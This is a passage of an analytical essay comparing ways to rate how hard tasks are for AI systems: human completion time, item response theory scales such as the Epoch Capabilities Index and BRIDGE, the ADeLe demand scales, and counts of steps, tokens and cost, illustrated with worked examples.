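The companies also measure themselves and decide what to publish. METR, an outside organization, investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A rate of progress doesn't show whether longer tasks are harder for Anthropic's agents, which would require success rates by task length.

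A company could remove most of these doubts by drawing a random sample from all the work its researchers do, including the work they keep for themselves. It would give each task to both an agent and a timed researcher, and outside experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. With a few hundred tasks, the company could estimate separately how task length and kind of work affect success rates, and find out how many of the tasks that agents fail are also too hard for people.

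## Difficulty scales computed from AI results

Every test so far has needed someone to time human work or estimate how long it takes. Item response theory avoids this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it. The resulting scales can cover far more tasks than METR could afford to time, and can also help check whether human time is a good measure of difficulty.

### Three systems and four tasks

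In Rasch's model, a system's log-odds of success on a task are its ability, A, minus the task's difficulty, D:

log(p / (1 − p)) = A − D

As an invented example, suppose that three systems have each attempted some of four tasks many times, with these success rates:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 50% | not tried | not tried | 62.5% |
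| Y | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Z | not tried | not tried | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

The averages are misleading because X was tested only on tasks where Y did well, and Z only on tasks where Y did poorly. They make X and Z appear equally good and Y slightly worse. Tasks 2 and 3 also have the same average success rate, 62.5%, although Y did much better on task 2.

Y attempted all four tasks, so we can use its results to compare X and Z. On task 1, Y's odds of success are 9 to 1 and X's are 3 to 1. On task 2, Y's are 3 to 1 and X's are 1 to 1. Y's odds are therefore three times X's on both tasks, and Z's odds are three times Y's on tasks 3 and 4. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so if we set Y's ability at 0, X's is −1.10 and Z's is 1.10. Y's results then put the difficulties of tasks 1 to 4 at −2.20, −1.10, 0 and 1.10.

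These seven numbers reproduce every success rate in the table and predict the missing ones. X should succeed at task 4 about 10% of the time, and Z at task 1 about 96%. Real results don't fit this neatly, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely.

The zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, because only the differences matter.

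The calculation did not use human time. If people needed three hours for task 1 and five minutes for task 4, task 4 would still be harder for these systems. Latent difficulty is therefore useful for checking human time as a measure of difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian did when they fitted a curve that converts one into the other.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI publishes the scores. The index treats each benchmark as if it were a single task and uses a system's score, s, in place of a success rate:

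log(s / (1 − s)) = k · (A − D)

The extra number, k, is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability. Each benchmark has its own D and k, and each system has one ability, A. Two benchmarks with no questions in common can share a scale if enough systems have scores on both, because those systems serve the same purpose as Y in the example. According to Lewis, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

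Epoch has to choose the zero and the unit size of its scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension of the method, matches Epoch's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version of Epoch's index put GPT-5 at 2.7 only because Epoch had set the scale differently.

Epoch AI calls the scale's absolute values meaningless by themselves but considers the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. How much a ten-point rise improves a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's discrimination. In a hypothetical example, a system scoring 50% would rise to 73% if the discrimination were 0.1 per point, but only to 62% if it were 0.05.

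In 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index. The new method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), combines benchmark scores with prior assumptions to get a range of plausible values for each ability. It gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. A comparison can be more certain than the two models' separate scores, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty affects the scores of both models that took it.

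Epoch can add any benchmark that enough systems have been tested on, without paying people to do the tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, combining so many benchmarks makes the index harder to interpret. A reader can use a system's score of 150 to predict its results on other benchmarks, but not to tell whether it could do an afternoon's programming. No score on the index corresponds to METR's warning level of one month's work.

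### Turning points back into hours

Forecasters often want difficulty in hours, and they can convert index scores to hours by comparing them with METR's time horizons. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of about 18 minutes, or 29 for its later version. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher on the index, so those 20 points correspond to a five- to eightfold increase in horizon, or one doubling for every 7 to 9 points. If the same rate held, a system scoring 170, which is 20 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon of between 11 and 18 hours.

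A proper conversion would use many more systems, but it would still assume that each additional point multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise takes the logarithm of the horizon because this puts progress on an approximately linear scale. That assumption can be checked within the range METR has measured, but not beyond 16 hours, where forecasters most want to use it.

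Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model came from such a conversion, which could explain part of the gap he found between benchmarks and real work.

### BRIDGE

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used AI results to predict how long individual tasks take people. They combined results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software issues), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (hacking contests). They had results for about half of the possible pairs of AI system and task.

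The method first estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty and discrimination, using the same formula as the ECI but with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It then fits a straight line between latent difficulty and the logarithm of human time for METR's tasks, whose human times are known. Finally, it uses this line to predict the human time for any other task from its difficulty. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the predicted time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute task has a predicted time of about 115 minutes.

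The line fitted METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81, close to the 0.83 that Kwa and colleagues found using average success rates. Both values depend on including tasks that take only seconds.

Liu and colleagues then compared their predictions with human times from other sources. SWE-bench Verified has four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and the predicted times rose from band to band. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from task descriptions, did worse on both benchmarks.

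The 92.3% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Cybench has 40 tasks, and Liu and colleagues used only those that at least one system had solved, so the figure must mean 12 of 13 tasks, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. The R² was only 0.45. If both figures describe errors on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the recorded times can't have varied much, and predicting the same average time for every task would have put about 80% of them within a factor of two.

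Cybench uses the time of the first team to solve each challenge, while METR averages the times of professionals who succeeded. A method calibrated on METR's times should therefore predict longer times than Cybench's. The two language models did, and Liu and colleagues counted this as overestimation, but the models' estimates may be closer to the times METR's baseliners would have needed.

BRIDGE can also be checked against one of METR's own measurements. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 as the strongest system in their data and estimate its 50% horizon at roughly two hours, while METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes. Liu and colleagues had results for Opus 4.5 only on SWE-bench Verified, so its ability score depends on one benchmark and on how well that benchmark connects to METR's tasks. Six systems had results on both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet.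 Only GPT-4o had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench.

Removing half of the results at random hardly changed the difficulty ranking of the tasks (a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full data). But the results that are actually missing aren't missing at random, because none of the newest systems in these data attempted METR's tasks.

### What BRIDGE assumes

Liu and colleagues use METR's trend to justify a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They assume that ability rises steadily over time. METR's horizons double at a steady rate, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily and must be proportional to ability. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so they conclude that it follows the same straight line. But METR calculated those horizons by assuming this relationship between difficulty and human time, so its trend can't be evidence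 for it.

The fit on METR's tasks is evidence that human time tracks difficulty for AI, since the times come from people and the difficulties from AI systems. For tasks that nobody has timed, the predicted human time is only the latent difficulty converted into units of time. If agents keep failing at a five-minute job because a pop-up window moves, BRIDGE will predict that the job takes a person hours. Tasks with longer predicted times will therefore always look harder for AI, however long they actually take people.

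The same problem affects the trend Liu and colleagues report, with horizons doubling about every six months. They present it as independent support for METR's result, but it is only partly independent. Although most of the systems' results come from other benchmarks, METR's tasks determine how ability converts to hours, and the straight line turns any steady rise in ability into exponential growth in hours.

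The Cybench comparison is more useful as a test of human time than of BRIDGE. Its times come from human competitors and its difficulties from AI systems, so the R² of 0.45 measures how closely the two agree outside METR's suite. The agreement is moderate, and the range of times was probably narrow.

### Lewis's objection

In August 2026 Lewis argued that benchmark scores can show which of two systems is better but not how much better. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. Measuring how much better requires a scale on which equal steps always mean equal amounts, as they do for degrees Celsius.

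According to Lewis, a test score may not be proportional to the skill that the test measures, and that skill may not be proportional to what we care about. We can still rank systems as long as the better system tends to score higher. Claims about the size of differences, such as "progress has doubled", require both relations to be nearly proportional.

Equal steps in raw benchmark scores clearly don't have the same meaning everywhere, since the last few questions may be far harder than the rest. In the simple model from the worked example they do, because a step of 1.10 in ability triples the odds of success on every task. That holds only if all tasks have the same discrimination, and even then the steps measure only the odds of solving test tasks. Lewis doubts that someone with three times the odds of answering maths questions correctly is three times as good at maths.

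The ECI lacks this property because benchmarks differ in discrimination. Its steps also depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert scores into ability. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the systems differently. Lewis concedes that this mostly affects small differences between systems and barely changes the overall trend. BRIDGE uses the same curve, and converting its units to hours doesn't make them more equal.

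Lewis doubts that a system's capability is proportional to its horizon, so the objection may apply to human time too, even though two hours are always twice as long as one. METR's figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to horizon, the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which he finds implausible. He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs rises very steeply with difficulty. A mathematics problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon could take someone else weeks of study. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, a steady gain in ability will appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

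On this view, the logarithm of human time is the better scale. METR's formula already uses it, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps on this scale are not always equal steps in difficulty.

Lewis's objection therefore applies to human time as a measure of distance, but much less to human time as a description of a single system. Anyone can time people and run a system to check whether it succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, without knowing how two-hour tasks compare with one-hour tasks. An ECI score can't describe a single system in this way, because a score of 150 means something only in relation to other scores.

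### Has progress doubled?

The objection matters for METR's recent finding that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and the estimate has a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It is based partly on Anthropic's models, which have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025.

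Suppose a company's best model goes from 130 to 145 points in one year and from 145 to 175 in the next. The pace of progress has doubled if a point above 145 represents as much improvement as a point below it. If it represents only half as much, the pace hasn't changed. More benchmark results would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't show how much improvement a point represents.

Some comparisons of speed are valid even if a point represents different amounts of progress at different parts of the scale. If one company's models took twelve months to go from 150 to 160 on the index and another's took six, the second company made the same progress in half the time. This comparison requires only that the index ranks systems correctly. Comparing Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 is harder because the two periods cover different parts of the scale.

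Lewis thinks economic figures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, are the least bad measure. They show how much an improvement is worth to someone, though they also depend on competition and how quickly customers learn to use new systems.

### When the systems or the tests change

A task's latent difficulty depends on both the task and the group of systems tested. Suppose a new system, W, joins the worked example and succeeds at task 2 half the time and at task 4 90% of the time. Task 4 was much harder than task 2 for Y, but it is much easier for W. No single pair of difficulties can fit both systems, so the software estimates compromise values. The difficulties change, and so do the abilities of X, Y and Z, even though those three systems' results haven't changed. METR's horizons don't have this problem, because a system's horizon depends only on its own results and the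 human times.

Benchmark makers also write new tests with current systems in mind. Lewis notes that many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the models released from that year on. He calculates that these benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. This change in the tests could partly explain why progress appeared to speed up in 2024, though he considers the evidence far from conclusive. A change in tasks could also partly explain the speed-up in time horizons, because progress on METR's suite sped up at about the point where systems had mastered the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks began to matter.

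A single ability score also hides uneven skills. Two systems can have the same score if one is good at programming and poor at interpreting images, and the other is the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to the scale, which makes the problem worse, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It therefore tries giving each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Such a model can describe uneven skills, but it needs more data and no longer produces one ranking.

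Using a different mix of tests can change which model ranks first. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference.

All these methods have trouble with tasks that no system has solved. If every attempt at a task fails, a higher difficulty always fits the results slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. A Bayesian method gives a finite estimate, but one that comes mostly from its prior assumptions. Liu and colleagues left the unsolved Cybench tasks out for this reason. But unsolved tasks matter most for judging what future systems will be able to do. To rank them by difficulty, researchers need information from outside the AI results, such as how long the tasks take people or what skills they require.

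## Difficulty described by what a task demands

Researchers can describe what a task demands, such as specialist knowledge, careful reading or long chains of logic, and use that description to rate its difficulty before any AI system attempts it. This works even for tasks that no system has solved, which researchers cannot rank from AI results alone. Human completion time is one such description, but it combines all the demands into a single number.

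### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, tested whether language models make more errors on questions that people find harder. The questions included additions, anagrams and graduate-level science problems. According to IBM's *Large(r) language models*, the models came from OpenAI, Meta and the research collaboration BigScience. The researchers checked whether each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or avoided the question, and whether people noticed the wrong answers.

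The models did better on questions that people found easy. But however easy the questions were, the models still made some errors, and people could not be relied on to catch them. Library Learning Space reports that bigger, more refined models were more accurate but avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that having users check the answers won't solve the problem, because people trust the models too much.

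Human difficulty can therefore rank questions well without showing where a system is safe to use. If a model gets 97% of the easiest questions right and 30% of the hardest, someone who asks it 100 of the easiest questions will still get about three wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, so we can't tell from them how common the errors were. But even Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

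### Eighteen demand scales

A single difficulty rating doesn't explain why a system fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with 18 scales. Each scale rates one demand of a task from 0 (none) to 5 or more.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
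| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences, everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in public sources), Volume |

Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task. Zhou and colleagues included it because a test writer can make a question harder by adding more work of the same kind. For example, a system that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although each sum is no harder. A nineteenth number, Unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

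Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They used these proportions as a rule of thumb for the other scales, so that a level would mean the same on all of them.

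GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Before the discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other averaged 0.83. These results show that people who know the rubrics can apply them consistently, but not that the levels match how hard the questions are for AI.

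### How a system gets an ability profile

To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. They plot the system's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is how a time horizon is defined, but with a demand level in place of human time. For knowledge of natural sciences, they could use 3,785 questions, and Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

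Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the system's profile. The calculation uses only that system's results, so testing a new model doesn't change older models' profiles, as it can with latent difficulty.

A profile can also explain why a system fails. A system with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however much it knows about the subject. Among the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the main advantage of the larger ones was greater knowledge. Models trained to reason at length, such as o1, were better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The finding about other minds is less certain because it comes from only about 300 questions.

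### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues then trained a statistical model for each AI system to predict from the 19 numbers whether the system would answer a question correctly. They compared these models' predictions with those of two alternatives that used the question's text. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The other was a small Llama model they had trained further on the questions and results.

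Each score below is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages give more weight to stronger systems.

| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
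| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the Llama model predicted success as well as the demand levels did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each system, while training with the demand levels took four seconds on an ordinary processor. The demand levels predicted better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the alternatives.

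Prediction was less reliable for reasoning models. The score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a lack of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from describing 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that six scales predicted almost as well as the full set. They expected much of the predictive power to come from Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability, none of which describes a kind of thinking.

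*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), by the ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, compares them with METR's measure. The team found Volume very predictive but argues that adding the other scales improves prediction substantially. This doesn't settle whether the other scales would improve on METR's human times, because the Volume scores are GPT-4o's estimates, not timings of people, and the questions resemble short-answer exam questions rather than jobs that take a day.

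Researchers could make a fairer comparison by rating the tasks in METR's suite on the demand scales. They could then predict success on task families left out of the fit, using human time, demand levels or both. They would have to choose a few scales in advance, because with only 79 families a model with 19 inputs could easily fit chance patterns.

*Scales++* (2025) uses demand ratings to select a small set of questions to stand in for a large benchmark, and omits Volume and Atypicality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published capability scales in June 2025. With these, experts assign levels to AI systems directly, which the ADeLe Team considers simpler for policymakers but less robust than using test results.

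### Human assumptions in the scales

Zhou and colleagues drew their categories from research on people, animals and AI. They left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because they considered these uninformative about machines. But in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

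The levels are a more serious problem because they depend on how many people would succeed. A rater who follows the rule of thumb would give closing a moving pop-up window a low level on every scale, even though AI agents have trouble with it. Human completion time has the same weakness. Each step up a scale leaves about a tenth as many people able to succeed, but the steps need not be equally hard for a machine.

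The raters may not follow the rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known test of understanding false beliefs might be level 4 for modelling other minds. Under that rule, only about one person in 1,000 should pass the test, but most children can pass it by about age five.

Poorly set levels don't necessarily ruin the predictions, because the statistical model learns from each system's results how its success varies with the levels. But the model can't distinguish between two tasks with identical ratings. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of categories matters little if researchers then test which ones are predictive. Those tests would identify useless categories but not missing ones. To find missing categories, researchers could look for pairs of tasks with the same ratings where a system consistently succeeds at one and fails at the other.

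Researchers can also base the categories on what makes agents fail. *OSWorld 2.0* labels its tasks using ten types of challenge, and agents did worst when they had to infer unstated information, track many items, resolve contradictions or keep up with changes. Different systems can have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 earned more of the available points than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that required visual precision (51% to 44%), but fewer on tasks where the agent had to ask the user for help (43% to 52%). The second comparison includes only six tasks.

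### What a task costs the machine

Researchers can measure a task's difficulty by how many actions the AI takes, how many tokens it uses or how much money it spends, instead of by how long people take. They can also look at how much context the task requires and how soon a mistake shows. They can estimate these two by inspecting the task, but they need an attempt or a sample solution to count actions, tokens or money.

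**Steps.** On the original OSWorld, where tasks take about 30 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 83.5%. On *OSWorld 2.0*, it took an average of 190 steps when limited to one action per step. If every step carried the same risk of failure, its success rate would fall to about 32%, but it fell to 18.5%. The difference in how long the tasks take humans explains the drop better, though the benchmarks also differ in ways other than length.

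Step counts also depend on the software around the model. When Opus 4.8 could take several actions per step, it needed only 103 steps and completed 20.6% of the same tasks. Raising the step limit doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

A system may use more tokens when it struggles with a task, so high token use can be a result of difficulty rather than its cause. A low token limit can also cause failure, as it sometimes did when AISI tested GPT-5.5 on long cybersecurity tasks. Cost is a poor guide to which systems succeed. On *OSWorld 2.0*, MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 both completed 4.6% of tasks, at average costs of about $2.40 and $6.60 per task. Opus 4.8 cost about twice as much as Opus 4.7 ($72 versus $34), but its completion rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher.

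*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once, or its context. Software can summarise earlier work so that a long task fits into a short context, but the summary may omit something important. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often lost details they had found early on. On issues from METR's own code repository, AI systems had trouble with the wider context of the code. Both observations come from studying attempts at tasks, so they suggest that context matters but don't measure how much.

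**Feedback.** Chen and colleagues report that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If an attempt with 200 actions fails, the result doesn't show where it went wrong. METR's messiness factors include the lack of a way to check answers, but Kwa and colleagues combined it with 15 other factors, so their result doesn't show its separate effect. Feedback is useful only if the system acts on it. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, and sometimes submitted work after noticing a problem.

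### Two one-hour tasks

Suppose two tasks each take a skilled person an hour. In one, an AI system adds a date filter to a reporting program, using a well-documented library and tests that run in seconds. In the other, it prepares a concert programme for printing. It has to find the running order in a chat program, crop photographs in an image editor, arrange everything in a layout program and upload the result to a printer's website. Halfway through, the organiser posts a change to the running order.

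For a system with a one-hour horizon, METR's formula predicts a 50% success rate on both. The other measures, with invented values, separate them.

| Measure | Coding job | Concert programme |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Logical reasoning | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Attention and scanning | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Actions | 40 | 200 |
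| Context (new material read) | 20,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens |
| Money | $0.41 | $30 |
| First sign of a mistake | Seconds later, from a failed test | Days later, from the printed copies |

If the system has an ability of 4 in formal sciences and logical reasoning but 3 in attention and scanning, its profile predicts success on the coding job and failure on the programme. The predicted failure depends on the rater giving the programme level 4 for attention. Most office workers could probably do the programme, so a rater who followed the rule of thumb would choose a lower level, perhaps 2, and the profile would then predict success on both tasks.

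To turn the number of actions into a success rate, suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of causing a mistake that ruins the result. The system then succeeds 82% of the time at the coding job and 37% at the programme. If the tests let it find and fix four out of five mistakes in the code, its success rate rises to 96% on the coding job but stays at 37% on the programme.

The programme requires 15 times as much context because it takes more actions and each screenshot adds more tokens than a few lines of code. The gap in cost is even larger. The costs in the table are based on the system rereading everything so far before each action, at $1 per million tokens, so doubling the number of actions roughly quadruples the total reading. Keeping only a summary of earlier screens would make the job much cheaper, but the system might forget the change to the running order.

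### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Predictive power | Cost of rating a task | Clarity to outsiders | Stability as models change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Strong in software, weak in some other fields | High with timed people, low with estimates | High | The times stay valid, but their link to success may change |
| Latent difficulty | Good for systems similar to those already tested, poor for unsolved tasks | Low if results already exist | Low | Changes with the systems tested |
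| Demand levels | Good on short questions, less so for reasoning models | Low with a language model as rater | Moderate | Levels stay fixed with the same rubric and rater |
| Steps, tokens and money | Mixed | Requires an attempt or sample solution | High for money, lower for the others | Low |
| Context and feedback | Plausible, but little direct measurement | Low, by inspection | Moderate | The task stays the same, but systems may handle it better |

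Demand levels are the best alternative to human completion time for rating many new tasks cheaply, at least when the tasks are short questions. Their main disadvantage is that they describe each task with 18 numbers, which are harder to understand than one. An outsider knows what an hour of work means but has to read a rubric to learn what level 4 in critical thinking means.

The scales will also need to change as AI systems improve. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at level 5, and the best systems answered many of them correctly. They propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5 or more into levels 5 to 10. If the new levels followed the rule of thumb, about one person in a billion could answer a level 10 question, so nobody could check the top of the scale by testing people.
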